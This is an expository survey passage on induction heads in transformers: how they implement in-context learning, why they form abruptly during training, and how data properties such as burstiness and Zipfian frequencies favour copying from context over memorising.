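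D'Angelo and colleagues trained networks on sequences drawn from a vocabulary of five tokens, where each token depended on the previous two. When the next-token probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, networks without a start token spread their attention over partial matches, while those with one relied on exact matches and the start token. Both came close to the best possible predictor. They also generated sequences in which contexts ending in the same token tended to have similar continuations, which made partial matches informative. On these sequences, networks used partial matches even with a start token, and did better than any method that adds a fixed constant to the counts. A hand-built model with two trainable numbers did as well as the fully trained networks.

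One of the networks, a standard transformer with feed-forward blocks, had similar attention patterns, so the result doesn't depend on the simplified architecture used in the proof. But nobody has proved which values of $\beta$ are best. In the networks trained on related contexts, a match on the most recent token counted for more than a match on the older one, which makes sense when contexts that share their last token have similar continuations.

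### Neighbours far apart in the sequence

In all these examples, the relevant context comes immediately before the prediction. Kazemian and colleagues studied cellular automata, where it usually doesn't. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at each step according to the states of their neighbours. Writing the grid out as one long sequence can put neighbouring cells far apart.

In the simplest automata, each cell has two possible states, and a rule sets its state from the cell directly above it in the previous row and that cell's left and right neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The model reads the beginning of a pattern produced by an unknown rule and has to continue it.

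The first layer has to collect four cells into each position's vector. Three of them determine the next state. The vector must also contain the three that determined the position's own state, so that the position can serve as an example later, and two cells belong to both groups. The second layer then compares the three cells that determine the next state with the three that determined the state at each earlier position, and averages the states that followed the matches.

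Kazemian and colleagues tested two-layer transformers on one- and two-dimensional grids. On fixed rules that were not used in training, the models predicted at least 99.99% of cells correctly, even when they continued from their own predictions. For random rules, which give each state a probability, the models' predictions differed from smoothed counting by less than 0.005 nats. Random rules are more demanding in one respect, because uneven attention among the matches distorts the counts. It does no harm under a fixed rule, where every match has the same outcome.

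The researchers also blocked attention to the cells that each layer needs according to their theory. Accuracy fell, whereas blocking the same number of randomly chosen cells had little effect. This is causal evidence that the models use the cells identified by the theory. However, two features of the experiments made the task easier. The arrangement of neighbours stayed the same throughout each experiment, so the first layer could learn it in advance. Every test sequence also began with at least one example of each possible neighbourhood, so the model always had the information it needed.

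### Early evidence for a larger role

Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. They studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and gave six arguments for their hypothesis. The table shows how well they thought each argument supports it.

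| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time in training | medium | medium | medium |
| Smeared keys change when both appear | medium | medium | weak |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | strong | medium | not tested |
| The same heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | plausibility only |
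| The mechanism is known and should help | weak | – | – |
| Measurements look similar in small and large models | – | – | analogy only |

The best evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablation. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing heads showed that induction heads were responsible for almost all in-context learning. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues think this happens because removing those heads makes ordinary prediction worse, so copying from the context can improve predictions more. If so, the measure depends on more than a model's ability to use its context.

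Feed-forward blocks make ablation harder to interpret. Removing a head can disrupt a feed-forward block that depends on its output, even if the head itself contributes little. A head can also seem unimportant because another has the same function. Olsson and colleagues therefore conclude that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with feed-forward blocks, but they see only suggestive evidence that these heads account for most of it.

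"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not ablate heads in its large models, partly because a bigger model has more heads to remove and each test takes longer. The evidence for these models is mostly correlational. In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in the same early part of training in which induction heads formed. But only about 15 copies of each large model were saved over the whole of training, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous. Other heads that combine information across layers may also form at that point, and large models have room for more of them.

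Olsson and colleagues also found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that both copied random tokens and performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another worked on lines such as "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line contained a colour or a month, and whether it contained a fruit or an animal. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type. This suggests that induction heads can match meanings as well as identical tokens, but a few chosen examples can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

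## How induction heads form during training

Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period of training. In small models trained on artificial data, the loss often stays almost flat for a long time, then drops steeply as these heads appear. Researchers call this a phase change. Its suddenness is surprising because each training step changes the weights only slightly.

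The usual explanation is that the parts of the circuit are little use without each other. A previous-token head doesn't help until a later head uses the information it writes. The later head can't find the right position without that information, and finding the position doesn't improve the prediction unless the head also raises the logit of the token there. While all the parts are weak, improving any one of them hardly changes the loss, so training strengthens them slowly.

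### A toy model of the plateau

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with three vectors whose product has to match a target. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(a,b,c)=\frac12\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{\text{true}}b_j^{\text{true}}c_k^{\text{true}}-a_ib_jc_k\right)^2.$$

Suppose each vector is a single number, the target product is 1, and all three numbers start at 0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is $-(1-abc)\,bc$, which is only about −0.01 because $b$ and $c$ are small. As the numbers grow, they make each other's slopes steeper. If training follows the slope continuously with a learning rate of 1, the numbers take 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5. With $c$ fixed at 1 from the start, the other two take 1.7 units. With both $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, $a$ takes 0.6 units and the loss falls exponentially, with no plateau.

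The point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point. The slope there is zero in every direction, but the loss falls along some paths from that point and rises along others. Singh and colleagues show that a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along a path where it falls lowers the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$. With only two vectors, the drop would be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much larger when $\varepsilon$ is small. By this argument, the more parts depend on each other, the longer the plateau should last.

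### Clamping parts of a transformer during training

To find the corresponding parts of a real induction head, Singh and colleagues trained attention-only transformers with two layers of eight heads. Each training sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeated one of the images. The network had to give that image's label. There were 50 characters and five labels. The labels were assigned at random in every sequence, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising a label for each character.

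Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%. Guessing among all five labels would give 20%, so the network had learned to choose from the two labels in the sequence but not to tell which was right. It gave them about equal probability, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Then the loss dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The network also did well on characters and label pairs withheld from training.

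The researchers then repeated the training while clamping some activations at the values a perfect induction head would produce. To clamp the matching step, for example, they fixed all of a second-layer head's attention on the correct label. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels as the output logits. If the loss still had a plateau, the parts left to learn must have depended on each other.

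Networks with different random starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so copying finished weights into a new network, though simpler, isn't a fair test. A second layer given a finished first layer learned much faster when that first layer came from a network with the same starting weights.

The table shows what happened when only one second-layer head was active. The durations are approximate.

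| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to training without clamping |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, lasting 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting 50,000 iterations |
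| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the phase change: the first layer's copying of the previous token, the matching of queries to keys in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. When they increased the number of possible labels, copying the label became much slower to learn and the phase change came later. Most earlier work had treated this final step as easy and concentrated on finding the right position.

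A more common method is to save checkpoints during ordinary training and measure each part's progress in them. For instance, researchers can make the attention perfect in each checkpoint and use the remaining loss to judge how well the network copies. By this measure, copying also seemed to appear suddenly. But in ordinary training, how fast copying improves depends on the other parts, so this method can't show whether copying would be learned smoothly by itself, as clamping can.

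One problem with clamping is that it changes the task the network has to learn. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their first-layer clamp makes the task somewhat easier because it separates information that would normally overlap in the residual stream. Clamping can also produce solutions that ordinary training does not. When the researchers forced a head to attend only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one.

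The three parts are also less separate than they appear in the table. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and its other five heads contributed to copying. When the researchers removed the outputs of those five heads while keeping the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%.

### Why removing one head can mislead

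By the end of ordinary training, all eight second-layer heads behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any one of the others had almost no effect. This might suggest that none of the heads matters much.

Keeping only one of the eight heads gave a different result. The strongest head reached 98%, and another reached 75%. The seven weaker heads together also reached about 98%. Each head therefore contributes, but the others can make up for its loss, so tests that remove one component at a time call for caution, including in larger models.

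The network doesn't need so many induction heads to solve the task. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each of the eight heads could learn the task on its own, but the phase change came later. The extra heads seem to speed up training.

They also asked whether later heads form to correct the errors of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. The strongest head alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. One weaker head was right on 65% of all sequences but only 56% of those 1,553, which suggests these sequences were simply harder. But when the researchers gave each head perfect attention, two of the weaker heads made almost no errors on the labels the strongest head copied least reliably.

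### From single-token counts to pair counts

Edelman and colleagues observed a different partial solution in transformers they trained on random Markov chains, most with two or three different tokens.

At first, the networks gave every token the same probability. They soon learned to base their predictions on how often each token had occurred in the sequence, and the loss levelled off. After a long plateau, it dropped again as they learned to count which tokens had followed the current one. In the sequence a b a a b a, four of the six tokens are a, so a network at the intermediate stage predicts another a with a probability of about 2/3. A network at the later stage gives b the higher probability, because b followed two of the three earlier a's.

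Edelman and colleagues tracked this change by comparing the network's predictions with those of each strategy. During the second drop, the predictions moved away from single-token counting towards pair counting. One-layer networks never made this transition. When each token depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages and used all three-token sequences in the last.

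Single-token counting appears to slow networks down in learning to count pairs. When the researchers changed the training data so that token frequencies no longer helped with prediction, the networks learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau. This held even when the networks were tested on sequences from the original chains.

To explain the order of learning, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with no softmax. A vector $v$ in the first layer controls how far back to look, and a matrix $W_k$ in the second layer controls which tokens match. Both start with all entries equal. For two-token chains, the first training step already pushes $W_k$ towards matching identical tokens, but it mostly makes the first layer favour the current token instead of the previous one, which would be correct. The next step pushes the first layer towards the previous token, but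 only after the second layer has begun to match correctly.

The theory also predicts a side effect, which the researchers then found in ordinary transformers. While learning to look one token back, the first layer also begins to look three, five or a larger odd number of tokens back, but not two or four. A chain with two tokens, a and b, shows why. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that a is followed by a, plus the probability that b is followed by b, minus 1. It is positive if tokens tend to repeat and negative if they tend to alternate. The relation between tokens $j$ steps apart depends on $\lambda^j$, which has the same sign as $\lambda$ when $j$ is odd. Looking back an odd number of tokens therefore gives a hint about whether the next token will repeat. When $j$ is even, $\lambda^j$ is never negative, so looking back gives no such hint.

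Unlike ordinary transformers, the simplified model spends little or no time on single-token counting, although it can represent that strategy. The proof that two steps are enough to learn pair counting switches to specially chosen chains for the second step and uses a different loss from the experiments. Edelman and colleagues say the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in ordinary transformers.

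### The order in which the weights are learned

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) obtained more direct evidence about this order by freezing some weights while training others. They generated sequences of 256 characters in which most characters followed the pair statistics of Shakespeare's text. Within each sequence, a few "trigger" characters were instead always followed by the same character, such as "a" by "b" and "t" by "s", but these pairings changed from one sequence to the next. The network could store the Shakespeare pairs in its weights, but it had to learn each trigger's pairing from the sequence itself.

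An ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer and feed-forward blocks was tested on predicting the character after a repeated trigger. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, its accuracy was over 99% and its induction head responded only to those characters. When the triggers changed between sequences, accuracy was 95% and the head responded to any repeated character. A one-layer network reached about 55% accuracy.

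To study training in detail, Bietti and colleagues simplified the network. They fixed the embeddings and several other matrices at random values, combined each layer's query and key matrices into one, and used a single linear feed-forward layer. For learning the induction head, three matrices remained:

- $W_O^2$ converts what the second-layer head copies into a prediction.
- $W_K^2$ determines which positions match in the second layer.
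- $W_K^1$ makes the first layer attend to the previous token.

They treat each matrix as an associative memory, a store of input-output pairs. If $u_i$ is the input vector for one item and $v_j$ the output vector for another, a matrix can store links between them as

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_ju_i^{\top}.$$

Random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular to each other, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ gives approximately the sum of the outputs linked to item $i$, with little interference from the rest. The researchers could therefore check during training how many of the correct links each matrix had stored.

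When $W_O^2$ was frozen for the first 300 iterations, the other two matrices learned nothing, but $W_O^2$ could learn the correct links while the others were frozen. Even if the second-layer head attends equally to all positions, the characters it averages always include the one that follows a repeated trigger, whereas other characters are no more common than usual. That difference is enough for $W_O^2$ to learn how to convert each character into a prediction, although the predictions remain poor.

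Once $W_O^2$ had learned the links, the network could learn where to attend. The freezing experiments suggest that the network learns $W_K^2$ before $W_K^1$, although training them together worked better than training either alone. When the researchers trained the whole simplified network, it learned the Shakespeare pairs before it formed the induction head.

Bietti and colleagues also proved that three training steps, one each on $W_O^2$, $W_K^2$ and $W_K^1$ in that order, can produce an induction head. The proof assumes very long random vectors and unlimited data. It also imposes the order, so it shows that the order works but doesn't show that an ordinary network has to follow it. The researchers report similar observations in experiments with more complex networks. However, *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) warns that freezing weights to force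 training into stages can hide how heads affect each other. A network with one head per layer also can't show how several heads in a layer come to specialise.

### Nineteen numbers, of which three matter

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived a similar order without imposing it. Their task lists $N$ item-label pairs and then repeats one item, whose label the network has to predict. They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer with one head per layer, and found that its weights had a simple structure matching the usual induction-head mechanism.

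Muşat and colleagues then simplified the network so that they could follow its training mathematically. The simplified network appends each attention layer's output to the residual stream instead of adding it, uses one matrix for queries and keys, and has no value matrix. Its input and output vectors have length $D$, and it has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D=64$. They proved that 19 numbers describe all of these weights throughout training.

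The proof relies on symmetry. It assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the average over all possible data, and that rotating the item, label or position vectors doesn't change how likely they are. A rotation then can't change the average training step. In the simplest case, the only matrices that no rotation changes are multiples of the identity matrix, so a single number describes a whole block of weights. Blocks that link items and labels by position can also contain a multiple of one fixed matrix. Zero weights have this structure and no training step breaks it, so the weights keep it throughout training.

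In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. They control attention to the previous token ($\alpha$), matching ($\beta$) and output ($\gamma$). When the researchers trained only these three and fixed the rest at zero, the induction head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner. The finding that the other 16 are unnecessary comes from these experiments, not from the theorem.

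Muşat and colleagues proved that when only these three numbers are trained, $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$, where emerging means reaching 1/2. At the start, attention averages over the context, and the correct label's share of that average is proportional to $1/N$. This weak signal is enough to train the output layer, so $\gamma$ emerges after a time proportional to $N$. The second layer can then start to learn matching, but the first layer is still averaging and provides only a weak signal about which item goes with which label. The two weak signals multiply, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Once matching works, the first layer gets a strong signal and $\alpha$ emerges quickly.

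For long contexts, the total time is therefore proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the induction head take about four times as long to form. This result also assumes that all input vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, that training is continuous, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. The researchers' simulations agreed with the bound. In the ordinary transformer, they examined the structure of the finished weights, not how the time depends on $N$.

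### A phase transition in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied only the previous-token head, which they call a copy head. Their network has a single layer with one head and no mask, and it learns to output the token before each position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable after the network has been given $P$ training sequences, assuming in advance that small weights are more probable. They did not follow the training step by step.

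The calculation reduces the attention pattern to a mixture of two simple ones:

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{u}{L}+\begin{cases}w/\sqrt{L} & \text{if } j=i-1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $L$ is the sequence length. The number $u$ sets the strength of equal attention to every position, and $w$ sets the strength of attention to the previous token only. With little data, the preference for small weights favours equal attention. More data makes attention to the previous token worth the larger weights it requires.

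With ordinary softmax attention, each of the two patterns is a separate local optimum. In one setting, attention to the previous token became the better optimum at about 300 training sequences, and the most probable pattern jumped to it. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition, as when water freezes. With linear attention, which replaces the softmax with simple scaling, attention to all positions grew continuously from zero once there was enough data, and attention to the previous token gradually replaced it as the data increased further.

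Networks trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, closely matched these predictions. But these networks had the same simplified design that the theory assumes, and for linear attention the researchers reported only the runs that reached the best solution. They did not test the theory on an ordinary two-layer transformer, where the previous-token head forms alongside an induction head. The calculation also assumes very long internal vectors and strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network fits the training data.

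### Comparing the explanations

The toy model with three vectors explains why interdependent parts learn slowly, but it plateaus before it has learned anything. The transformers trained on image labels and Markov chains had already learned partial solutions when their losses levelled off. Both solutions could work without attending to particular positions. With two pairs in the context, the averaging in Muşat and colleagues' account would give both labels equal weight, much like the 50% plateau Singh and colleagues observed.

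Training can also slow down at a partial solution. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves this for a simplified transformer that must predict each token from several previous ones. When the weights use fewer previous tokens than the task requires, the slope of the loss approaches zero as the context gets longer and the weights get larger. A network that reaches such a partial solution will learn slowly for a while, even though a better one exists.

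The partial solution may help or delay the final one, depending on the layer. In the analyses of Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues, the output weights learned from averaged attention are a necessary first step. In the Markov chain task, early training instead pushes the first layer's attention towards the current token, and that attention must later shift to the previous token. This would explain why removing the benefit of single-token counting sped up learning, but nobody has tested both effects in the same network.

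Several studies identify attention as the slow part to learn. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) attributes the phase change in repeating earlier tokens to attention patterns being learned abruptly, and *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) also finds that attention is central to ending plateaus on algorithmic tasks. However, copying became the bottleneck when Singh and colleagues increased the number of labels, so the slowest part depends on the data.

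The results of Lavie and colleagues suggest that interdependence alone doesn't determine how sudden the change is. Their softmax and linear networks both need suitable attention and suitable output weights, but only the softmax network changes suddenly. They also point out that a formula for how long an induction head takes to form, such as the $N^2$ bound, can't be used to distinguish a true phase transition from a fast but continuous change. However, their transition appears when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data, so it doesn't directly explain a plateau within one training run.

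A model can gain an ability suddenly without a sudden change in its training data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, in a model trained on text, the examples that most influenced induction heads were spread evenly over training.

The parts of an induction head can also develop because another strategy uses them. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that in-context learning could not emerge quickly in their task without the slower development of a strategy that combines the context with associations stored in the weights. The two strategies share parts of the network, but they also compete, and the slower one eventually replaces in-context learning.

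## When training data favour copying from context over memorising

In most of the induction-head experiments, labels or transition probabilities changed from one sequence to the next, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising them. Natural text often allows both copying and memorising. If an article has already named Canberra as the capital of Australia, a model can complete a second mention by copying from the first or by using an association stored in its weights. Either strategy can produce a low training loss, so the loss doesn't show which one the model uses.

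Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, designed a task with this ambiguity. Each sequence contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one more image for a 12-layer transformer to label. A character usually keeps the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the final character appears three times among the eight pairs, so the network can copy its label. A second character also appears three times, so choosing the most common label isn't enough. The other sequences contain random characters, so the network usually has to rely on labels it has memorised.

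Two kinds of test sequence distinguish copying from memorising. To test in-context learning, the researchers used characters withheld from training and labelled them 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, so memorised labels don't help and guessing gives 50% accuracy. To test in-weights learning, they kept the training labels but left the final character out of the context. Guessing among the 1,600 labels then gives 0.06% accuracy. Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, also swapped labels between training and test. A network that copies then gives the new label, while one that relies on memory gives the old one.

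### Data properties that favour copying

In-context learning improved and in-weights learning declined when Chan and colleagues made more of the training sequences bursty. Text is bursty too, since a name that is rare overall can occur many times in one article. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, had the same effect. With more characters, each one appears less often, which slows memorising. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters.

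Less stable links between images and labels also favoured copying. In one experiment, each character had several possible labels but kept the same one within a sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one meaning within a text. In another, the researchers replaced the single image of each character with drawings by 20 people. This strengthened in-context learning, which surprised them because varied drawings make it harder to match images of the same character, but the variation evidently hampers memorising even more.

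These changes all improved one kind of learning at the expense of the other. Networks learned both to memorise and to copy from context when character frequencies followed a Zipfian distribution, where the character with rank $r$ appears with frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With 12,800 characters and $\alpha=1$, the ten most common make up 29% of all draws, compared with 0.08% when all characters are equally common. Networks memorised these ten and still used the context for new characters, though they never memorised the rare ones. With $\alpha=2$, the top ten make up 94% of draws, so there is little to gain from learning to copy. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on how the network is trained.

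The architecture mattered as well. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters never did better than chance on the in-context test.

### What sets the moment of abrupt learning

Reddy reproduced the main effects using random vectors instead of images, and a two-layer attention network with a three-layer classifier on top. He suggests that memorising and copying from context develop at different rates until the loss is close to zero. Having more classes or more variation within a class slows memorising, while having more examples of the relevant class in the context speeds up copying. With Zipfian data, the network memorises common classes early, but the many rare ones keep the loss high enough for an induction head to form.

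His network always ended up memorising if any of the training sequences were non-bursty, because copying can't solve those sequences. But Chan and colleagues' larger networks learned to copy even when only 90% of sequences were bursty.

The number of possible labels also affects when copying appears. Reddy's sequences had $N=8$ pairs and $L=32$ possible labels. Before a network can tell which label in the context is correct, it can raise its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 by choosing any label that appears there. During this slow phase, the output weights learn to convert copied labels into predictions, and then the loss drops suddenly as the induction head forms. Reddy's simplified loss, when all the labels in the context are different, is

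$$\text{loss}=\log\left(1+(N-1)e^{-z}+(L-N)e^{-z'}\right).$$

Here $z$ is how far the correct label's logit exceeds that of another label in the context, and $z'$ is how far it exceeds that of a label outside the context. At the start, the slope of the loss with respect to the strength of the output weights is

$$-\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)},$$

which is −0.044 for these values. If $L$ is also 8, every label appears in the context, and choosing among them gains nothing. The slope is then zero. In experiments of this kind, only two of six networks learned to use the context properly, and the other four settled on a worse solution.

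Muşat and colleagues found that longer contexts delay induction heads. They suggest that burstiness could act like a shorter context by bringing items of the same class closer together.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, analysed whether a one-layer transformer first learns to memorise labels or to copy them from context. One layer is enough because each item shares a position with its label. Their network memorised when the dataset had far fewer than about 10,000 item-label pairs and used the context when it had far more. Near that threshold, the random seed affected whether a network memorised or used the context, and networks rarely did both.

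Nguyen and Reddy argue that whether their network learns to copy depends on how quickly it memorises, rather than on whether it runs out of room to memorise. In their simplified model, the attention part initially learns at a rate proportional to $c/N$, where $N$ is again the number of pairs in the context and $c$ is the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. With two possible labels, $c$ starts at 1/2. Once the memorising part is 99% sure of every label, $c$ is 0.01 and the attention part learns 50 times more slowly. If memorising is nearly perfect before copying develops, copying never develops. A larger dataset takes longer to memorise, so copying has more time to develop. Limited capacity may still be the cause in other architectures.

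### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues trained for about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, using only bursty sequences. Accuracy on the in-context test rose, peaked and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. The data did not require the network to switch away from copying, since copying could have solved every training sequence.

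The properties that favour copying mostly delayed the decline of in-context learning. With more characters, it peaked higher and fell more slowly. When the total number of images was fixed at 256,000, in-context learning was stronger and lasted longer with 12,800 characters and 20 images of each than with 1,600 characters and 160 images of each. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the fall, and an exponent of 2 prevented in-context learning. Making the network deeper had no consistent effect.

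A penalty on large weights stopped the decline throughout the training runs, provided it wasn't too strong. Penalising only the feed-forward or image-processing layers also helped, but penalising only attention didn't. This fits with Nguyen and Reddy's network, which lost in-context learning when they penalised the attention weights more than the feed-forward weights. Uneven penalties can't be the whole explanation, though, since the 2023 networks also lost in-context learning without any penalty. The decline doesn't always happen either, as Reddy saw none in his simulations.

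### Competing strategies with shared parts

In 2025, Singh and colleagues examined what replaces in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only network given two image-label pairs in each context. Late in training, the network had memorised which label belonged to which character but could only output a label that it found in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning. The network usually chose the correct label when it was in the context, even if it was next to the wrong image, but was barely above chance when that label was missing.

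To track the change, they swapped the labels of the two characters in the context. Early on, the network mostly gave the swapped label, and later it gave the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

In both strategies, heads in the second layer find a label and copy it to the output. The first layer determines how they find it. For in-context learning, first-layer heads act as previous-token heads. Later in training they attend to their own position instead, and the second layer matches the final image directly to its memorised label. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except before the initial phase change. Putting an earlier first layer into later checkpoints brought back the earlier behaviour.

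The shared second layer explains how the strategies can help each other. When labels changed with every sequence, so that only in-context learning worked, a new network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training. Second layers from a network whose training data made in-context learning useless also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into its training. Later ones were probably too specialised. A network that had fully learned the slower strategy did not develop in-context learning when switched to data that allowed both strategies.

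Singh and colleagues suspected that memorisation replaces in-context learning because the final image is usually a different drawing from the matching one in the context, whereas a memorised label never varies. When they made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network.

Nguyen and Reddy, by contrast, treat the two strategies as largely independent. The difference may arise because their network can memorise in its feed-forward layers, whereas Singh and colleagues' network has no such layers and must use attention for both strategies.

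### Memorising a pool of Markov chains or estimating a new one

Edelman and colleagues drew a new Markov chain for every sequence. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew all their training sequences from a fixed pool of 4 to 2,048 chains. A network can memorise the pool and work out which chain produced a sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities by counting, as if the chain were new.

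For example, suppose the pool has two equally common chains with tokens a and b. In the first, each token repeats with probability 0.9. In the second, each token changes to the other with probability 0.9. The sequence so far is a b a a b a, which has four changes and one repeat. A memorising model weights each chain by the probability that it would produce these steps:

$$\text{repeating: }0.1^4\times0.9=0.00009,\qquad \text{alternating: }0.9^4\times0.1=0.0656.$$

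The alternating chain gets 99.9% of the weight, so the model gives b a probability of about 0.90. An estimating model, which uses only the counts, gives b a probability of 0.60, the smoothed estimate worked out earlier for this sequence.

If the sequence comes from the alternating chain, the memorising model is right almost at once. But if it comes from a new chain in which tokens change with probability 0.6, the estimating model will put that probability close to 0.60 after 300 steps, while the memorising model will still put it at about 0.90, the closest match in its pool. The memorising model's average loss will be 0.98 nats, worse than the 0.69 it would get by treating the two tokens as equally likely.

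Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a pool of chains with ten tokens and tested them on chains from the pool and on new ones. After 839 training steps, the error on new chains fell abruptly once the pool held about 64 chains. With larger pools, the networks did almost equally well on old and new chains. The threshold also depended on network size. With 128 chains, an induction head formed after about 600 steps and lowered the error on both kinds of chain. With further training, the error rose again, but only on new chains, so the general ability faded here too.

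In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) varied the number of chains in the pool from 1 to 10,000, each with 30 tokens, and the length of the network's internal vectors from 8 to 512. With few chains, the larger networks memorised them. With many chains, networks with vectors longer than 32 numbers learned to estimate new chains and developed induction heads, while smaller ones learned neither to memorise nor to estimate. A single chain was enough for networks to learn estimation if the researchers randomly relabelled its tokens in every sequence. There are about $2.7\times10^{32}$ possible relabellings, so memorising one set of transition probabilities was no longer useful.

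A network that had learned to estimate new chains could still do poorly on chains of a different kind. When the researchers trained on chains in which most of the probability went to a few successors, then tested on chains with more even probabilities, the error rose considerably, possibly because the network had learned a correction suited only to the training chains. The best estimate here adds $\alpha$, rather than 1, to each count, where $\alpha$ now measures how even the probabilities tend to be. If a token has had a particular successor 4 times out of 10, the estimate is 0.32 with the training value of $\alpha=0.1$, but 0.13 with $\alpha=1$.

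The network also did worse on chains with fewer than 30 tokens. It couldn't process chains with more than 30 because it had no vectors for the additional tokens. Lepage and colleagues then trained a larger network with new random vectors for the tokens in every sequence. It was slightly less accurate on familiar kinds of chain, but its error grew less as the probabilities became more even, and it could handle more than twice as many tokens as in training. The larger size alone doesn't explain these improvements, since it did not help networks with ordinary token vectors.

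### Image-label pairs and token sequences

Diversity discourages memorising in both kinds of data, but the thresholds of 10,000 pairs and 64 chains aren't comparable. Each pair has one of two labels to memorise, while each ten-token chain has 90 independent probabilities. Changing what a symbol stands for from one sequence to the next also discourages memorising in both, whether researchers give characters several labels or relabel the tokens of a chain.

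In-context learning also fades in both tasks, but probably for different reasons. In the image task, using identical drawings was enough to make it last. In a Markov chain, every occurrence of a token is already identical, but memorising the pool still helps because counts from a short sequence are imprecise. In 2023, Singh and colleagues also saw fading when they replaced the images with token vectors from the language model LLaMa, but they kept the item-label pair format.

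The evidence for burstiness, variation within classes and Zipfian frequencies comes from item-label pairs, and the evidence for a reused second layer comes from image-label pairs. The Markov chain studies did not vary burstiness, and variation within a class has no direct counterpart when a token is always the same symbol. For ordinary text, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measure how often and how reliably pairs of neighbouring tokens repeat, which is related to burstiness.

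## How Boolean-circuit reasoning benchmarks are built

An induction head predicts a token that already appears in the context, but to evaluate a Boolean circuit, a model has to work out values that its input doesn't give, then use them to work out others. Each gate is one step. NOT flips a single bit. AND outputs 1 if both input bits are 1, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is. There are sixteen possible two-input gates, because a gate can output 0 or 1 for each of the four input pairs, but reasoning benchmarks usually use only a few.

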